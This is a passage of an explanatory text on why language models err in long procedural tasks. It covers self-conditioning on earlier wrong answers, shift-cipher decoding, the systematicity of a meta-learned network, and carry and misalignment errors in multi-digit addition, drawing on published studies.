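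Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so earlier mistakes cannot fully explain the decline. But accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. With a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

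Thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer, did not self-condition. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may make models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The context also no longer included the models' working from earlier turns, and their new working did not refer back to their earlier answers. Writing out working was not enough by itself, since Gemma3 models with an ordinary chain of thought still self-conditioned.

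Written working greatly increased the number of additions that models could do in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Grok 4 managed 384. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six.

The planting experiment shows that errors in the history cause further errors, but the new errors may not be slips. A model learns what a task is from the examples in its prompt, and a history of wrong totals is a set of bad examples. These might make the model slip more often, or they might teach it a different procedure. One could test this by planting totals that are always 10 too high. If the model then began adding an extra 10 at each turn, it would have learned a bug.

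Self-conditioning is also harder to isolate when an agent's mistakes have effects outside the text. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of the annotated failures from three tests of agents, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that saves a wrong value leaves the error in both its history and the saved data. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at such a point, edited the history and had another model continue. With a note pointing out the mistake, the model got 66% of the next few items right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value lowered that share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the saved data. When the error remains there, we can't learn how the model would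 have done without the mistake by cleaning only the history.

### When the first error comes late

Self-conditioning raises the error rate only after the model has made an error, so it cannot make the *first* error more likely at step 200 than at step 20. A rising hazard rate therefore needs another explanation, unless the model made earlier mistakes that the researchers did not count, such as ones it later corrected in its working.

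The error rate may rise because the later steps are harder. Serval's model had to number 400 records and say whether it had seen each record's code before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its hazard rate for errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. Some codes reappeared after a gap of 150 records, which cannot happen early in the task, and the model missed 20 of 80 of these repeats in the second half. At gaps of 5 or 40 records, it missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it did not get worse at the same task. However, it wrongly reported 39 new codes as repeats in the second half, compared with 1 in the first, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse them with.

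The error rate may also change because of where the steps fall in a long problem, even if they are equally hard. In Zhao's 48-step problems, Qwen3-8B was much more likely to make its first error in the second half than it would be under a constant hazard rate. Zhao then gave it steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem, starting from the correct value. Its error rate returned to roughly the level of an ordinary 24-step problem, so the later calculations were not harder in themselves. Restarting from a correct intermediate result is therefore a useful way to test whether later steps are harder, but it removes both the long lists and the model's earlier working, so it can't show which of them caused the extra errors.

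A hazard rate that stays low and then jumps at a particular length suggests that the system has changed its method or run out of some resource. Dai and Fan's models showed this pattern, counting accurately up to a certain number of items and then losing count. The cause can be as simple as a full context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process. When Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 12B ten words per turn, the conversation filled the window partway through the run, and the share of answers in an invalid format jumped to 100%. If each run reaches its limit at a different step, the average over runs will rise smoothly and hide the jumps.

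Bugs can also make errors more common as a task goes on. A system that never slipped on the running-sum task but mishandled every total of three or more digits would make no errors at the first turn, when no total can exceed 99. Its error rate would then climb, because the correct total has at least three digits 25% of the time at turn 2, about 58% at turn 10 and about 86% at turn 100. This system would not respond to planted errors as the real models did, but larger totals could account for part of the decline in accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found even with a correct history. One could check this by starting some runs from a large total and seeing whether the errors appear at the first turn.

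## Which input features predict the errors

Slips, bugs and missing rules can all make errors more common as a task gets longer. Input features that should not affect the answer are often more useful for telling these causes apart.

### What a procedure ignores

Column addition takes more steps when the numbers have more digits or the columns produce more carries, but the steps don't depend on whether the ink is red or black, or whether the sum is about apples or money. A system that runs column addition unreliably may do worse on sums with many carries, because it has more chances to slip, but it should do equally well with either ink color.

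The colour of the ink is an *irrelevant feature*, a property of the input that the correct procedure ignores. If an irrelevant feature predicts a system's errors, the system is probably not just running the correct procedure with occasional slips.

A feature predicts errors if the error rate over many inputs differs with and without it. Adding "please" may make adder D fail a sum that it would otherwise get right, but "please" doesn't predict errors, because it corrects about as many sums as it causes to fail.

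Features that change the number of steps still predict the errors of recent models. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort predicted what real programs would print, and was right 93% of the time on short inputs and 77% on long ones. Random slips would explain the lower accuracy on long inputs, but so would other faults.

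### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. To decode it, you move each letter back three places.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers to separate a task's difficulty from its familiarity. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter words, some ordinary ("mariner") and some nonsense ("xcbrouw"), with every shift from 1 to 25. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how probable each word was as text. They prompted the models to write out the decoded letters one at a time and then give the whole word.

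Someone who decodes by counting along the alphabet needs $k$ steps per letter for a shift of $k$. But the alphabet wraps round, so moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Taking the shorter direction, each letter needs

$$\min(k,\,26-k)$$

steps. The hardest shift is then 13, which is also by far the most common one in internet text, because people use it to hide spoilers and the answers to puzzles. A system that counts should do worst at 13, and one that relies on memory should do best there. The probability of the decoded word is irrelevant to both ways of counting.

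Prabhakar and colleagues worked out what accuracy should look like under several kinds of processing:

| Processing | Accuracy as the shift grows from 1 to 25 | Probable and improbable words |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic: exact rules without noise | Always 100% | Equal |
| Noisy, always counting backwards | Falls throughout | Equal |
| Noisy, counting in the shorter direction | Falls until 13, then rises | Equal |
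| Memorized | High at 13, with smaller peaks at other common shifts | Equal |
| Probabilistic: favours likely answers | No particular shape | Probable words much better |

For example, if every step along the alphabet has a 1% chance of going wrong, a system that takes the shorter direction correctly decodes a seven-letter word shifted by $k$ with probability $0.99^{7\min(k,26-k)}$. This probability is 93% for shifts of 1 and 25, 75% for a shift of 4 and 40% for a shift of 13.

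The models' results combined several of these patterns. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and was high again by 25. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words but only 26% of the least probable.

To test each influence separately, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a right answer change with each of several features while the others stay fixed. If $P$ is the probability that GPT-4 decodes a word correctly, their model was

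$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1 I+\beta_2 O+\beta_3 F+\beta_4 k+\beta_5\min(k,26-k)$$

Here $I$ is the log probability of the encoded word, $O$ is the log probability of the right answer, and $F$ is how often the shift occurs in a large collection of web pages. Every feature except $I$ had a statistically significant effect, with $p<10^{-15}$ in each case. So GPT-4's errors depended on the number of steps, as a noisy procedure's would, but also on $O$ and $F$, which the procedure doesn't use. With thousands of answers, though, even a small effect can be highly significant. The regression also assumes that each feature shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the values of the others.

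### Where the irrelevant features enter

GPT-4 wrote out its letters before giving the word, so the researchers could check the two separately. They reported the results for 100 words of each kind at shifts of 4 and 13. Adding up their counts gives the following:

| Shift and type of word | All letters right in the working | Final word right | Wrong letters, right word | Right letters, wrong word |
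|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26% | 53% | 34% | 7% |
| 4, improbable | 21% | 8% | 1% | 14% |
| 13, probable | 16% | 70% | 55% | 1% |
| 13, improbable | 16% | 26% | 19% | 9% |

The probability of the word had little effect on the letters in the working but a large effect on the final word, which often did not match those letters. In an example from the paper, a model that has decoded S, T, A and Z might write STAY, a more probable word. This helps if the Z was a mistake, but makes the answer wrong if STAZ was correct.

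These figures cover only two shifts. Prabhakar and colleagues say that the letters in the working were generally right more often than the final word, so probable words must have gained less at other shifts.

The change from STAZ to STAY could be seen as a bug triggered by an improbable right answer, or as a sensible way to deal with slips. Someone who reads "the hrose ran away" in a smudged letter will assume that the writer meant "horse", and will usually be right. In either case, the decoding before the change may still follow a general procedure, because an irrelevant feature can affect a system's answers through one extra stage without affecting the rest.

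Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump at 13 to memory, but it could also come partly from the way GPT-4 sometimes confused the two directions. To decode F with a shift of 22, you can go back 22 places or forward 4, and both lead to J. GPT-4 sometimes went back 4 places instead, which leads to B. At shifts of 20 to 23, such errors were common enough to form a second peak among its answers. At 13 this confusion doesn't change the answer, because going forward 13 places and going back 13 lead to the same letter, so a noisy procedure has one fewer way to fail.

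This could help explain why the letters in the working were so good at 13. If every alphabet step carried the same risk of error, the results at a shift of 4 would imply that about 1% of words had all their letters right at 13, but 16% did. This explanation does not account for why GPT-4 went from wrong letters to the right word so much more often at 13, even for nonsense words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for this shift GPT-4 has a second, memorized route from the encoded word to the answer, which can override faulty working. These recoveries from wrong letters seem better evidence of memory than the jump alone.

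### Letters, numbers and temperature

GPT-4 was nearly perfect at every shift when given numbers instead of letters. It had to decode a sequence such as "5, 6, 13, 11" by subtracting the shift from each number and adding 26 if the result was negative. The two tasks have the same structure, so GPT-4 could have had the right procedure and failed only because of the symbols.

But the number version also changes the steps. Subtracting 12 from a number is about as easy as subtracting 2, whereas counting back 12 letters takes six times as many steps as counting back 2. The number version also doesn't require knowledge of the alphabet. Whether a feature such as the size of the shift is relevant depends on the procedure, so an observer has to say which procedure the system is supposed to be running before using this kind of evidence.

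In an intermediate version, GPT-4 still received letters, but the prompt listed each letter's position and instructed it to convert each letter to a number, subtract the shift, and convert the result back. GPT-4 was more accurate with this method than when it decoded the letters directly, but its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13. Familiarity with the shift therefore seems to matter even when the prompt gives an arithmetic method.

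With a shift of 13, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the share of words GPT-4 got right from 30% to 0.33%. Temperature would make no difference to a system that applied exact rules, because it would give the right letter a probability of 100%. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's calculation is noisy, and that some of the noise arises before the model chooses a token, since errors remain at a temperature of zero. However, any system that gives the right letter only slightly more probability than other letters, including a heuristic ensemble, will make more errors at a high temperature.

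GPT-4 needed to write out the letters. When the prompt told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, accuracy fell to about what it was without any working. Mistakes in the worked example did little harm. Accuracy was about the same when the example contained random letters, or when the prompt described a shift of 13 but demonstrated a shift of 14. GPT-4 must have learned how to decode during training and used the example mainly as a guide to the format.

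### Later models on the same ciphers

The idea of testing answer probability came from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier study from the same group. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded a sentence very badly in that study, they often produced a well-known saying or quotation, as one might expect of models trained to predict likely continuations.

Early models trained to reason at length still made more errors when the correct answer was improbable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for improbable answers. The model did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on the most probable answers, but better with 13 on less probable ones.

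McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour likely text as it writes its working, or may prefer lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, saw something like this preference for plausible answers in another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. When it decoded nonsense words, it often doubted its answer because the result was not English, and ran out of space before giving a final one.

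Musawi and Lu also asked DeepSeek R1 to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. It failed in all five attempts, although its working was correct. Four of the wrong answers had all the right letters but with two neighbouring ones swapped, so the model again went wrong when it put the letters together. *CipherBank* (2025) similarly found that R1 and o1 often came close to the right text without matching it, and suggests that they understood the encryption better than they carried it out. Near misses are weak evidence of that, because an ensemble with most of the right rules would also get most of the letters right.

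By 2026 the simplest form of the original task had become too easy. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) gave several models words to decode from Prabhakar and colleagues' collection. OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 93.6% correctly with low reasoning effort, 97.4% with medium and 98.4% with high. But all the words came from the most probable group, so we can't tell from these results whether o3-mini would do worse on nonsense.

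### A network that should ignore colours

Few words are equally probable, so cipher experiments can only compare words that differ in many ways. An artificial language allows a stricter test, because the experimenter can swap the words' meanings and change nothing else.

The best-known example comes from a long dispute about whether neural networks can be *systematic*. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and that neural networks give no reason to expect this. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to meet this challenge with a small transformer.

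The network learns a tiny new language from 14 examples in its prompt. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. The word "fep" triples the circle before it, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. The word "blicket" surrounds the circle after it with copies of the one before it, so "dax blicket lug" means red, blue, red. The word "kiki" swaps the parts on either side, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. One colour word, here called "zup", appears only by itself in the examples, but the network has to use it in longer phrases.

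The network trained on 100,000 sets of examples, each with its own rules. The meanings of the words varied at random, and the examples were shuffled. Neither the particular colour nor the order of the examples gave any clue to the right answer, so the network could have learned to ignore both. Lake and Baroni's best network answered every test question correctly, while human participants got 80.7% right on the same task.

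Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, took a network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic and gave it new phrases of similar complexity. One had the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". If "zup" means yellow, the correct answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. They tried the phrase with many assignments of colours to words, first with the examples in a fixed order and then with them shuffled.

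| Colour that appears only by itself in the examples | Right, fixed order | Right, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |

The standard errors are below 2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between yellow and green. No correct procedure for this language treats yellow differently. Shuffling the examples raised the average from 46% to 64%, so their order also mattered, even though it carries no information about the language.

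Nearly all of the wrong answers were one of two sequences. One came from grouping the words differently, so that "blicket" surrounded everything after it. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that the examples were not meant to teach this reading, but counting it as correct raises the network's average to 70% in the fixed order and 86% in shuffled orders. Colour may therefore affect the answers partly by changing how the network groups the words. A system that follows one procedure should still group them the same way for yellow as for other colours.

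Another test used 100 random phrases from the same language. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment of words and colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. The phrases differed in length and difficulty, but independent slips would rarely leave so many phrases always right or always wrong.

We do not know whether people would find yellow harder, but their errors on Lake and Baroni's task were not all random slips. Lake and Baroni compared two models of the human answers, both of which included the correct rules. One replaced symbols at random with a small probability, and the other also made characteristic mistakes, such as translating every word into a single circle. The second model predicted the answers much better.

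### Failing to repeat a circle once

Goodale and Mascarenhas next varied how many times "fep" repeats a circle. The network could learn to repeat it two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a circle once or nine times. In both cases it failed even when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it.

The failure at nine could come from slips, since nine repetitions take more steps than eight. It could also come from a fixed limit on the length of the answer. The failure at one is harder to reconcile with slips. Suppose that the network has a general procedure that writes the circle the required number of times and then stops. To repeat it twice correctly, the network has to write it once, write it again and stop. Repeating it once leaves out one of those steps and adds none. If $A(n)$ is the accuracy for $n$ repetitions, slips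 should therefore give

$$A(1)\ge A(2)\ge A(3)\ge\dots$$

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained Lake and Baroni's network in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* and found the opposite for the shortest results. The network scored 0% on rules with a one-circle result, but above 93% on simple uses of rules with results of two to eight circles.

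The explanation is that every function word in training produced between two and eight circles. When a rule required one circle, Willkomm and colleagues' network usually wrote two. When the right answer had more than eight, the network stopped after the eighth with a probability of at least 98%. The network could be following an otherwise general procedure with a bug that forces every result into the range from two to eight.

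Another of Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiments makes that less likely. They trained a new network, leaving out all rules that produced four circles. It could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, although it had practised with both smaller and larger numbers. A procedure with upper and lower limits would work for four. The result better fits an ensemble of separate rules for each number of repetitions. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to generalise to four easily, but did not test this.

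Lake and Baroni had warned that their method would not handle forms of generalization that the network had not practised, and the failures at one and nine are consistent with that warning. The failures are still evidence against the network having learned a general procedure for repetition, which would work for those numbers without practice. The effect of colour is more surprising, since the network had practised with every colour.

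### When one symbol is harder to read

Someone could object that a noisy procedure's errors may also depend on irrelevant features. A clerk who adds perfectly but cannot tell a handwritten 1 from a 7 will make more errors on sums with those digits. Column addition treats 1s and 7s like any other digits, but the clerk has to read them first and can misread them. Perhaps Lake and Baroni's network likewise has a general procedure but a poor internal representation of yellow.

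Something similar may happen in language models. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when decoding with a shift of 10, often confused the positions of S and T, the 19th and 20th letters of the alphabet. A model with this weakness could follow the correct decoding procedure and still do badly on words with an S in them.

The difference should show up when the symbol appears in other contexts. If a symbol is simply hard to read, it should cause the same trouble wherever the system has to read it. Let $e_s$ be the probability of misreading symbol $s$ each time, and let $g_c$ be the probability that everything else goes right in context $c$, which might be a type of phrase or a column in a sum. If the context requires the system to read the symbol $n$ times, the accuracy is

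$$A(s,c)=g_c\,(1-e_s)^n$$

For two symbols $s$ and $t$ in the same context, $g_c$ cancels:

$$\frac{A(s,c)}{A(t,c)}=\left(\frac{1-e_s}{1-e_t}\right)^n$$

So the ratio between the two accuracies should be the same in every context that requires the same number of readings, however hard the context is. In a heuristic ensemble, one type of phrase may have a rule that covers yellow while another has none. The effect of yellow then depends on the context, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

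In the invented example below, each phrase requires reading the colour once. The noisy reader misreads yellow 10% of the time and red 2%, and the rest of its procedure succeeds on 90% of easy phrases and 50% of hard ones.

| | Noisy reader, easy phrase | Noisy reader, hard phrase | Ensemble, easy phrase | Ensemble, hard phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 81% | 45% | 60% | 49% |
| Red | 88% | 49% | 88% | 30% |
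| Yellow ÷ red | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.63 |

The noisy reader's gap between yellow and red shrinks from 7 percentage points to 4 in the hard phrases, so comparing differences instead of ratios would wrongly suggest an interaction. Moving the digit pairs to other columns, which distinguished adder B from adder C, was a simple test of the same kind.

Lake and Baroni's network fails this test in several ways. In Goodale and Mascarenhas's results, accuracy with blue was 1.46 times accuracy with pink in the fixed order, but the ratio was 0.89 in shuffled orders. The phrase was the same and contained the colour word the same number of times. A reversal like this is especially strong evidence of an interaction, because no choice of scale can remove it.

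Nor can misreading explain why yellow did so badly in the fixed order. The phrase "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" contains "zup" twice. If misreading it caused all the errors, a success rate of 16% would mean that the network read it correctly about 40% of the time. It should then get "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which contains "zup" three times, right at most about 6% of the time. In fact, it got this phrase right in the same languages in which it failed the other one. (The answer is six yellow circles however one groups the words, so this success does not show that the network grouped them correctly.)

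Willkomm and colleagues found an interaction between rules. They taught their network two function words, one that reverses the parts on either side of it and one that keeps them in order. The network correctly answered every question that used the reversing word three times. But when the order-keeping word replaced the middle reversing word, it got every question wrong, and 80.5% of its answers were the correct answers for three reversals. The researchers then asked for the inner part of the phrase separately, and for the outer part with the inner result already filled in. The network got both right 98.8% of the time. If its only errors were independent slips in the two parts, it should have got the whole phrase right almost as often.

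### Where the interaction test fails

Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, two features can appear to interact when they don't. For example, o1's advantage with a shift of 13 appeared only on less probable words. Familiarity with a shift might matter only for unusual words, or accuracy on the more probable words may have been too high to show a difference. McCoy and colleagues used harder words for this reason.

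Small samples are another problem. Musawi and Lu had GPT-4o decode 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words at each shift. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it correctly decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the real texts, and 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts. The ratios of nonsense accuracy to real-word accuracy are 0.28, 0.50 and 0.47. The low ratio at 3 would make sense if GPT-4o had memorized examples with that shift, which is common in tutorials. But a difference of a few texts would bring the ratios close together, so these results cannot settle whether there is an interaction.

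Noise can also produce a genuine interaction. If attention leaks to similar tokens nearby, a network may read "yellow" well in one phrase and badly in another because of the surrounding words. Interference between features could have the same effect. The formula above assumes that a symbol has the same error rate everywhere, which may not be true of a real network. An interaction therefore rules out the explanation that one symbol is equally hard to read everywhere, but it doesn't rule out every noisy procedure.

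An ensemble can also pass the test if all of its rules for yellow are missing or weak to the same degree, because yellow will then cause the same trouble in every context. To make this coincidence less likely, an observer would have to test the symbol in many contexts. For GPT-4o, that would mean checking whether it also confuses S and T at shifts other than 10 and when it only has to alphabetize a list of letters.

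## Errors confined to one kind of step

Some errors have a clear trigger but don't occur every time it is present. They differ from bugs, which would produce the same wrong answer every time, and from slips, which could happen at any step. For example, when language models add long numbers, many of their errors occur at columns that add up to 9 or 10, but the models get most such columns right.

Bie and colleagues at Google documented these errors in February 2026. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked each model for the sum of each pair and told it to write just the answer, which gave 10,000 answers per model. When marking, they ignored commas and accepted a response if any number in it was the right answer.

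Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short Python script, and made mistakes when it didn't use the script or miscopied the result.

### Close carries and misaligned numbers

In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so 1 carries to the tens and the answer is 30. A model that fails to carry begins its answer with a 2. In 10 + 19, the units add up to only 9, and a model that carries anyway begins its answer with a 3 instead of a 2. Bie and colleagues call both *close carry errors*.

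To detect close carry errors, the researchers compared each answer with the correct sum from left to right and stopped at the first wrong digit. They counted a close carry error if that digit was 1 too small and the column to its right added up to 10, or if it was 1 too large and that column added up to 9. These totals include any carry the column receives. In 199 + 199, for example, the tens column adds up to 19, so it is not a close carry even though the answer, 398, has a 9 there.

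A random wrong digit would fit this rule only about 2% of the time. About 19% of the columns in random sums add up to 9 or 10, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits is off by 1 in the right direction.

A *misalignment error* occurs when a model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues tried shifts of up to ten places in both directions and counted a misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched one of the shifted sums. They did not require a longer match because models tend to make further mistakes as they go on.

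A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums with a probability of about 0.002%, since there are about a million possible six-digit beginnings. But wrong answers are not random, and some could match without the model having shifted anything. When the shift is six places or more, the shifted sum usually begins with the first six digits of one of the original numbers, so a model that started by copying that number would also match. The researchers excluded answers that copied a whole number, but not those that copied only the beginning. These partial copies probably didn't affect the results much, since the most common shifts were one place for the Gemini and Gemma models and three for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o.

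The two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers from every model:

| Model | Wrong answers with a close carry or misalignment error |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Some models also produced *runaway* answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

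The two main kinds of error also differ in how much of the answer they spoil. A missed carry can leave the rest of the answer intact, but misalignment affects nearly every column. This difference shows up in the *edit distance*, the number of digits someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct an answer. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' errors peaked at small edit distances, mainly because of close carry errors, and again at large distances, mainly because of misalignment.

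### Lengths divisible by three

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a number into groups of three digits from the left. A nine-digit number fills three tokens, but a ten-digit number leaves its last digit in a token of its own. The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also varied with number length in a cycle of three, and Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that Claude's tokenizer groups digits in threes too. The models whose tokenizers split numbers into single digits showed no such cycle, although they tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

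Column addition works the same way for 72 digits as for 73, so the remainder after dividing the length by three should not affect misalignment errors. Because it does, these errors are not just random slips in column addition. The models may still have a sound method of adding but have trouble working out which digits belong together. The most common shift is one place in models with one-digit tokens and three places in models with three-digit tokens, which suggests that the models misalign the numbers by a whole token.

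The earlier study *Tokenization counts* (2024) found an even stricter pattern, one much closer to a bug. When the model read digits in groups from the left and the answer had more digits than the numbers being added, it always got the fourth digit wrong, though the digit it gave instead varied haphazardly.

The same study found no clear relation between accuracy and the number of carries in a sum. This is compatible with close carry errors, because a sum with many carries need not have more borderline columns than a sum with few. A column is borderline if its total is near the cutoff between 9, which produces no carry, and 10, which does.

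*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that when small transformers got 20-digit sums wrong, the sums almost always had at least two carries in a row. But about 98% of random 20-digit sums have two carries in a row, so almost any adder's errors would show this pattern.

### Fifteen close carries

Bie and colleagues next asked whether a model is equally likely to fail at each close carry, regardless of how it did on the others. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and kept only those the model got right or got wrong through a close carry error. For each model, they chose one failure probability $p$ so that $(1-p)^{15}$ matched its accuracy on these sums. If failures are independent, the position of the first one should follow the geometric distribution described earlier.

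For example, a model that gets half of these sums right has a $p$ of 4.5%. In 1,000 sums, it should make its first error at the first close carry about 45 times and at the fifteenth about 24 times, because in many of the sums it will already have made an error before the fifteenth.

The observed error positions were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry. Bie and colleagues link this to the models' generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. GPT-5 made only a handful of these errors at each position, so its result is weak evidence either way.

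As adder B showed, the errors may not be random even when the fit is good. The model might always fail on the 4.5% of close carries that have some further property, such as a particular combination of digits in the columns to the right. It would then have a bug with a narrower trigger than "adds up to 9 or 10".

### Two explanations

A close carry error could come from a noisy carry detector, the explanation Wen and colleagues gave for Qwen3-4B. A column produces a carry if it adds up to at least 10, so when the sum is 9 or 10, a small error in the estimated carry potential $\Phi$ can push the estimate across the threshold. These errors would be slips, even though they occur mostly at one kind of step.

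The other explanation is the shortcut that *The Lookahead Limitation* proposes, in which the model considers only the next column when it anticipates a carry. Let $t$ be the total of the digits in that column, without any carry. If there are $k$ numbers, with $k$ no more than 10, the column can receive a carry from 0 to $k-1$. The carry it passes on is then at least

$$\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor \quad\text{and at most}\quad \left\lfloor\frac{t+k-1}{10}\right\rfloor$$

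where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values agree, the model uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one of them at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so 1 carries to the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry is 0 or 1 depending on the units. The rule doesn't use the units, so the model has an even chance of starting its answer with 3 instead of the correct 4. With two numbers, 9 is the only total that causes this problem. The model's errors may look random because it guesses, but they result from a faulty procedure that leaves out the units.

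### How well the lookahead rule fits

The study predicted that a model following the rule would get the first digit of a sum of two three-digit numbers right 97.4% of the time. This figure treats all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally common. But two random digits add up to 9, the most common total, a tenth of the time, so the prediction should be 95%. Without an example in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2%, Mistral-7B 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%.

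More informative tests used 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table shows how often the models got the whole answer right and how often the rule would get the first digit right:

| Kind of sum | Example | Lookahead rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens digits below 9, no carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens digits below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
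| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 94% |
| Tens digits add up to 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models made errors where the rule predicts them, but less often than it predicts, so they must also be using some information from the units. A model that used only the hundreds and tens could not distinguish sums like 256 + 142, which need no carry, from sums like 246 + 155, which do. If it carried in 60% of such cases, it would get 60% right when a carry was needed and 40% right when it wasn't. However often it carried, the two percentages would add up to 100. They add up to 148 for Mistral and 174 for Gemma-2-9B.

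The researchers suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to carry when unsure. This could explain why it did better when a carry was needed, but not why it did so well on both kinds of sum.

The study also trained probes on the network's activity just before it wrote the hundreds digit. The probes recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time in Mistral and Gemma-2, compared with 10% for random guessing, and did notably better on the tens digit. But a model could often anticipate a carry from a rough estimate of how large the units are, without the exact units digit.

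An intervention on Gemma-2-9B gives more direct evidence that the next column matters. The researchers gave the model 347 + 231, where nothing carries, but replaced the activity of its tens neurons with their activity on 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. So the tens neurons pass a carry to the hundreds, though the experiment does not rule out another route for information from the units.

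The lookahead rule leaves more cases undecided when there are more numbers to add. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds can be 2 or 3, depending on the units. The researchers expected their rule to set an upper limit on accuracy, but this assumes that the model picks either carry with equal probability. With three random numbers, a model that looks one column ahead and always picks the likelier carry would get 96.6% of first digits right, compared with the study's limit of 92.8%. In the first version of *The Lookahead Limitation*, from February 2025, Gemma-7B scored 96.5% with one worked example in the prompt. Overall accuracy therefore cannot show whether a model looks further than one column.

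Transformers can learn to look more than one column ahead. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers from scratch that added with 99.999% accuracy, using circuits that pass carries through several columns.

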